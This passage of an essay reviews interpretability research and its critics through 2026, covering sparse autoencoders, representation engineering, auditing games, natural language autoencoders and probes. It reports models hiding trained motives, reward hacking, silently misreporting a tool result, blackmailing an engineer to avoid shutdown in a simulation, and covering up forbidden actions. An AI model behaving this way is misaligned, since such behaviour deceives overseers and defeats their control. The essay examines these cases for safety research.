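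Their example of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, is a fairer test. Researchers there spent months in 2023 finding a group of components that seemed to handle one specific task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. This mechanistic work on a large model was slow and gave a partial answer. It supports the view that complete explanations are a long way off, but not the description "roughly nonexistent", because a partial answer can still be useful and the work may become less laborious if software takes over the searching.

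What they recommend is representation engineering, which means reading and changing high-level properties through patterns across many neurons, without tracing circuits. In a simple version, researchers write $N$ pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for instance by telling the model to answer honestly or dishonestly. They record the activations for each pair, $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$, and average the differences:

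$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

The dot product $v \cdot a$ then gives a reading of honesty for any new activation $a$. To increase honesty, researchers replace $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ while the model is running, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Hendrycks, who helped develop the approach, reports that he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, to edit their values, and to make them unlearn knowledge that could be misused.

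The argument from compression also applies to representation engineering. The direction $v$ is a few thousand numbers, a far shorter description than any circuit, and like any other summary it can fail on unusual inputs. Its advantage is that a researcher can find a direction in an afternoon and immediately test what it does. But behavioural tests can also mislead. When Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, they found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They covered several kinds of unlearning, so the finding isn't specific to representation engineering, but it shows why someone might want to look at the mechanism after the behaviour has improved.

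Both Amodei and Hendrycks had something at stake. Amodei runs a company with a large interpretability team, and he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Hendrycks recommended a method he had helped create. Nanda, by contrast, lowered expectations of his own field, which is some reason to take his doubts seriously.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered sceptics in general a few months later. Neural networks, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, pointed out, are closed, deterministic systems that people built themselves. They ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. He is right that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, since they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But good access doesn't make the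 explanation any shorter. Potts also observed that people had mocked neural networks themselves as a dead end. (His list of fields that were once unfashionable contains only ones that recovered.)

On safety, Potts mostly agreed with the sceptics. He could cite cases in which interpretability had improved models, including better language model designs from research on circuits, but no safety successes. He gave the example of a safety problem fixed by other means, the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis at any stage. Potts said that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would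 also invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail, which he thought inevitable.

Dmitry Vaintrob had taken up the complexity objection earlier, in reply to Segerie. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, he agreed that understanding every neuron in a model was neither likely nor desirable. He suggested that networks might resemble a bridge, whose stability an engineer can calculate from loads and strains without knowing how the atoms in the steel vibrate. Deception is a high-level behaviour, and if only a handful of such behaviours are active each time a model produces a word, checking every word for deception could take little computation.

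He also considered an objection from cryptography, that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could ever decode it. He granted that such networks can exist, but argued that training finds only learnable algorithms, which are probably much less well hidden. He offered all this as a plausible story and gave no part of it a probability above 50%. He was more sympathetic to the objection that very capable AI will arrive before the tools are ready. His bridge is an argument against giving up, and it also favours the higher-level approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

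### What the laboratories did

During 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of models and turned to pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose and judge their work by measurable results on present safety problems. The team explained the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They still regarded complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

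Part of the reason was disappointment. The errors in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of going away. Researchers also found that when they switch off one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one was doing. Most existing techniques work poorly on the long chains of thought and calls to outside tools that modern models use.

The other part was opportunity, because models had started to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested. Researchers had also become better at planting known flaws in models, which gives them the ground truth that Nanda had lacked, but only for those flaws.

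The team now starts with a proxy task, a problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and linear probes, and develop something more elaborate only when those fail. They learned to work this way from their research on SAEs. For much of 2024 they had measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how any particular error would affect a task someone cared about. They learned far more when they used SAEs on tasks. Their favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic, where researchers subtracted a single direction, derived from one pair of prompts, to stop a model from acting as if it were being tested.

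The team acknowledged that a proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly because the model in the test writes "I should lie now", but then miss a model that deceives strategically.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a broader objection in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*. Interpretability takes more resources than black-box methods, but under the new rules it has to outperform them. The projects that survive will be those that do, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. DeepMind's team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and Ngo's reply to Segerie is also an argument against that aim.

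DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving, then try it. This works well when they already have a hypothesis, but it is less useful earlier, when they are exploring a model without knowing what they will find. The team allows such exploration but aims to limit it to two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the results. Two weeks seems short for a field whose basic concepts are still in dispute.

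The dispute had resumed by October 2026, when Cammarata argued that neurons had been readable all along. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in his work while the company was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it. Other researchers were less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, as reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

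Anthropic's interpretability team also announced a change in priorities on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to reverse-engineer models completely, but this had proved difficult. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's other reasons were more about the need for interpretability. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to work out why. He was also concerned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make black-box monitoring less effective. Anthropic had moved away from the programme that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised and begun to study models at several levels of abstraction, but Lindsey's conclusion about how much interpretability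 matters was the opposite of theirs.

The most promising new tools put a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a version in which one copy of a model describes an activation in ordinary language and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild but doesn't directly reward a true description, so a fluent account of what the model is thinking may still be wrong.

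Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company has at most a year to meet the 2027 goal, and these tools are quite different from the circuits that had made Amodei hopeful.

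## How Segerie's predictions compare with the record to late 2026

Around the end of 2024, during LessWrong's annual review of older posts, Segerie graded his own claims from *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Under the post, he put each claim in one of five bands, from "basically wrong" (less than 10% likely to be right) to correct (more than 90%).

| Claim of 2023 | How likely Segerie thought it was right |
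|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems | over 90% |
| Safety research should be more diverse | over 90% |
| Models will probably reason in readable English | 70–90% |
| People can read little new knowledge out of a model's internals | 70–90% |
| A list of features would not show that a model is safe | 70–90% |
| Interpretability gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| One can probably do better without interpretability | 30–70% |
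| Auditing deception through internals is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Nobody can list a model's features | 30–70% |
| Interpretability does harm by aiding capabilities | 10–30% |

Segerie had softened his view mainly because of SAEs. Friends of his had tried the idea earlier without success, so Anthropic's results surprised him. Representation engineering also impressed him, as did a simple probe that detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. But a few months later, in March 2025, DeepMind's team published disappointing SAE results, which made the evidence that had moved him most look considerably weaker.

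### Prediction and the list of features

Segerie was most confident that interpretability doesn't predict future systems, and he still looks right. The closest thing to a counterexample came in 2026, when Anthropic researchers suspected a particular fault in a model's training data from descriptions of its activations, and then found it. That was a real prediction, but it was about why an existing model behaved as it did. In December 2026, Lindsey still listed anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as something his team needed interpretability for.

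Segerie's first opinion of enumerative safety has held up better than his second, softer one. Even when he softened his view, he noted that SAEs captured only about 65% of the variation in a model's activations, so a model rebuilt from them would perform very poorly. He also suggested that an SAE trained on a sleeper agent, using only text without the trigger, would find no deception feature, though he granted that this thought experiment might be a bit unfair to SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues later found much the same weakness in constructed data, where SAEs mostly missed the rare features. Nobody has since produced a list of features that could support a safety case, so this claim has held too.

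### Auditing a model for deception

By the end of 2024, Segerie thought "out of reach" had become a little too strong. He proposed saying instead that auditing for deception was currently much simpler without interpretability. The best test of both claims is a model that Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic built for an auditing game in 2025.

The researchers trained a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5, in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a preference against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win, an auditor had to find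 the one motive behind all the odd behaviour.

Three of the four teams that played found it. The fourth could only query the model and had neither its weights nor its training data. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success is weaker evidence against black-box methods than Segerie's critics needed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the interpretability tools that helped in earlier rounds did so by leading auditors to the incriminating data. Automated auditors failed when they used an SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents.

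A developer may not be able to find such data, because a bad motive could come from a handful of examples among billions or from no particular example. So Anthropic's researchers repeated the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one copy of a model describes activations in words and another reconstructs them from the description.

The first copy, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation $a$ in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description $t$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only $t$. Training makes the error in the rebuilt activation small:

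$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - R(t) \rVert_2^2, \qquad t \sim V(a)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it generates several descriptions of the same activation and gets more reward for those that help the reconstructor rebuild it. If both start as plain copies, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in that position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on summaries by another model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. The pair accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activations after this initial training and 60–80% after full training.

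Since the loss doesn't reward true descriptions, the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

In the auditing game, an automated auditor with an NLA and no training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, it found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

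This is a clear gain over black-box questioning, but the failure rate is still at least 85%. Some details also make the gain less impressive. The researchers amended the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, which was reasonable but probably favoured the new tool. The NLA's weights came from the target model, so the invented documents had shaped them too. An NLA applied to a later layer produced no mention of reward models. When auditors could search the data from the first stage of training, they did well by doing so, and the NLA added nothing.

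The NLA also didn't help auditors find many more of the odd behaviours, though it did help them see what the behaviours had in common. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026 shows the same difference between finding behaviours and understanding them.

An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. This was visible in the output, but the NLA's descriptions also showed that the model had come to represent the user as really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

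In another case, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer, and a separate trace of its circuits supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Again, a behavioural test had found the problem, and examining the model's internals helped to explain it.

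### When a model suspects a test

Studying a model's internals has been more useful for finding problems when the model suspects that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signs of this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. DeepMind's team later cited the experiment as a good example of pragmatic work.

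The NLA extended this to suspicions the model doesn't voice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as suspicious if any of the NLA's 50 descriptions referred to a test. In a test of whether the model would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, 16% of responses were suspicious by this measure, though the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

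Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers could check only whether they rose and fell as expected. Strengthening an internal direction associated with being tested raised the figures, and weakening it lowered them. They also tended to fall when the prompts became more realistic. But the percentages themselves mean little, because the rule of counting any one of 50 points is arbitrary. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA found less suspicion than the model expressed openly, because most of the 50 points were in other parts of a long response.

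Models had been writing "this looks like a test" in their reasoning for some time, so the phenomenon was already known. Studying the models' internals added evidence that it also happened when they didn't mention it in their text. The researchers acknowledge that asking the model a follow-up question might have shown the same, though a deceptive model could lie in reply.

NLAs can also produce false claims. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring points. Both findings are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims an auditor cares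 about.

Some causal evidence suggests that the NLA's descriptions aren't just plausible stories. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to replace the reward with a penalty and turned the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The setting was fragile, and the result didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model, but a purely invented description probably couldn't have had this effect.

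Segerie was partly right about auditing. He called auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", but examining a model's internals can now contribute to an audit. His guess that laboratories would mostly find deception through prompting has been more accurate, because they have usually noticed the bad behaviour first and examined the internals afterwards.

### Doing better without interpretability

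An audit can take days, so a developer has time to generate several hundred words for each activation it examines, but a monitor has to keep up with a model as it runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tests probes for monitoring, which need much less computation.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut its designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire's researchers looked for it in three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks, and found it in 50–96% of attempts. Their broad definition includes copying a remembered solution and even reasoning about hidden tests, which many people would hesitate to call cheating.

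To find an internal sign of it, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between simple, made-up code examples, much as in representation engineering. They then looked for ordinary web text that strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a quirk of the code examples. Probes for this signal caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and they worked well outside their training data.

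Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a reason to favour this result. Still, the result bears directly on Segerie's first claim, because a method that reads activations found things that a method that reads text missed. The models were capable, and nobody had deliberately trained them to misbehave.

The probe offers little support for reverse-engineering models, since it needs neither circuits nor a dictionary. SAEs also didn't reliably help the auditors in Anthropic's game. Segerie wrote at the end of 2024 that he couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task outside toy models. The same review mentioned a possible exception from Sieve, a small company that reported that SAEs steered a model more precisely than prompts did. His first claim still fairly describes the search for complete explanations, but it has failed for some uses of model internals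 more broadly.

### New knowledge from a chess program

Segerie said in August 2023 that people who probed AlphaZero had learned nothing new about chess. About ten weeks later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that they had used AlphaZero's internals to teach four grandmasters new ideas.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that could explain its choice of a plan over several moves. For each candidate concept they took the sparsest direction $v$ that fitted a set of constraints:

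$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the constraints for the concept hold}$$

The researchers kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if a second AI system could learn it from examples. They then made a set of chess puzzles from each remaining concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

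Those percentages rest on very few puzzles. Each player got four puzzles per concept at each stage, so the three players tested on three concepts got 12 per stage and the one tested on four got 16. The players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. That is encouraging, but some of the later puzzles may have been easier.

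The players' comments are perhaps better evidence. One player missed AlphaZero's idea in all four puzzles on a concept, then found it in two of the next four. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which in one line lets it give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and then continue developing. Provoking a pawn move was familiar, but the quiet queen sacrifice goes against what chess players learn. The players didn't learn other concepts, and one player solved a puzzle before the lesson but missed one on the same concept after it.

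Segerie called this a "very cool paper" but thought it was closer to a detailed study of AlphaZero's behaviour, guided by some analysis of its internals. He has a point, because the grandmasters never saw an activation. They learned from moves, as Go players do, and Schut and colleagues used the internals to choose which moves to show them. To find out how much that choice mattered, they would have needed a second group of grandmasters to study an equal number of AlphaZero's surprising moves, picked without the concepts. Segerie also expected future general-purpose systems to teach such ideas in conversation, which would make the procedure unnecessary.

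Choosing well from millions of positions is still a contribution, and nobody had shown before that a model's internals could be used to do it. Segerie's claim that people can extract only a little new knowledge from a model has partly held up.

### Readable reasoning

When Segerie graded himself, it still seemed that models did their serious thinking in written English. By December 2026, Lindsey had reported that newer models do more of this thinking without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

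This weakens Segerie's preferred alternative to reading activations. If a model works out a harmful step without writing it down, a monitor that reads text can judge only the action, which may look innocent. More capable models can also do more reasoning between written words, so text monitoring becomes less effective as the need for it grows.

Segerie doubted, though, that a network could plan a takeover in a single forward pass, which would take far more than solving a hard problem without writing out the reasoning. An agent that works for days still leaves notes and actions behind, and using one model to review another's actions and written reasoning has become common practice, much as he hoped. He also recommended that developers avoid designs that reason in activations instead of text, and he worried about a proposal from Meta to build one. That advice looks better now than it did then.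 His prediction has partly held, but it is less well supported today than when he reviewed it.

### Harm and crowding

Segerie came to think he had probably been wrong to predict that interpretability would do harm by advancing capabilities. He knew of one new model design that drew on an interpretability discovery, and he doubted it would matter much. He also thought interpretability tools made it easier to delete a capability than to add one. Potts has since cited other improvements to model design that came from research on circuits, so interpretability has helped capabilities somewhat. But nobody has traced a major advance to interpretability, and the prediction of serious harm has failed so far.

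Segerie stood by the other half of his argument, that interpretability gives false assurance, and this half has partly held. His evidence was mostly a false claim that investors had made to politicians, which Casper had complained about. That is the kind of thing Segerie had warned of. But there is no known case of a company or government relaxing a precaution because of such assurance, and the laboratories' own researchers have become more careful about what they promise.

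Segerie's remaining complaint was that too many junior researchers choose interpretability. He was pleased that ARENA and two other training programmes had since broadened their teaching, and he was very confident that he had been right to leave technical research to co-found the French Center for AI Safety. Neither fact shows whether the proportion in 2023 was too high. The claim remains untested because nobody has tried to measure what those researchers would otherwise have worked on and how much good it would have done.
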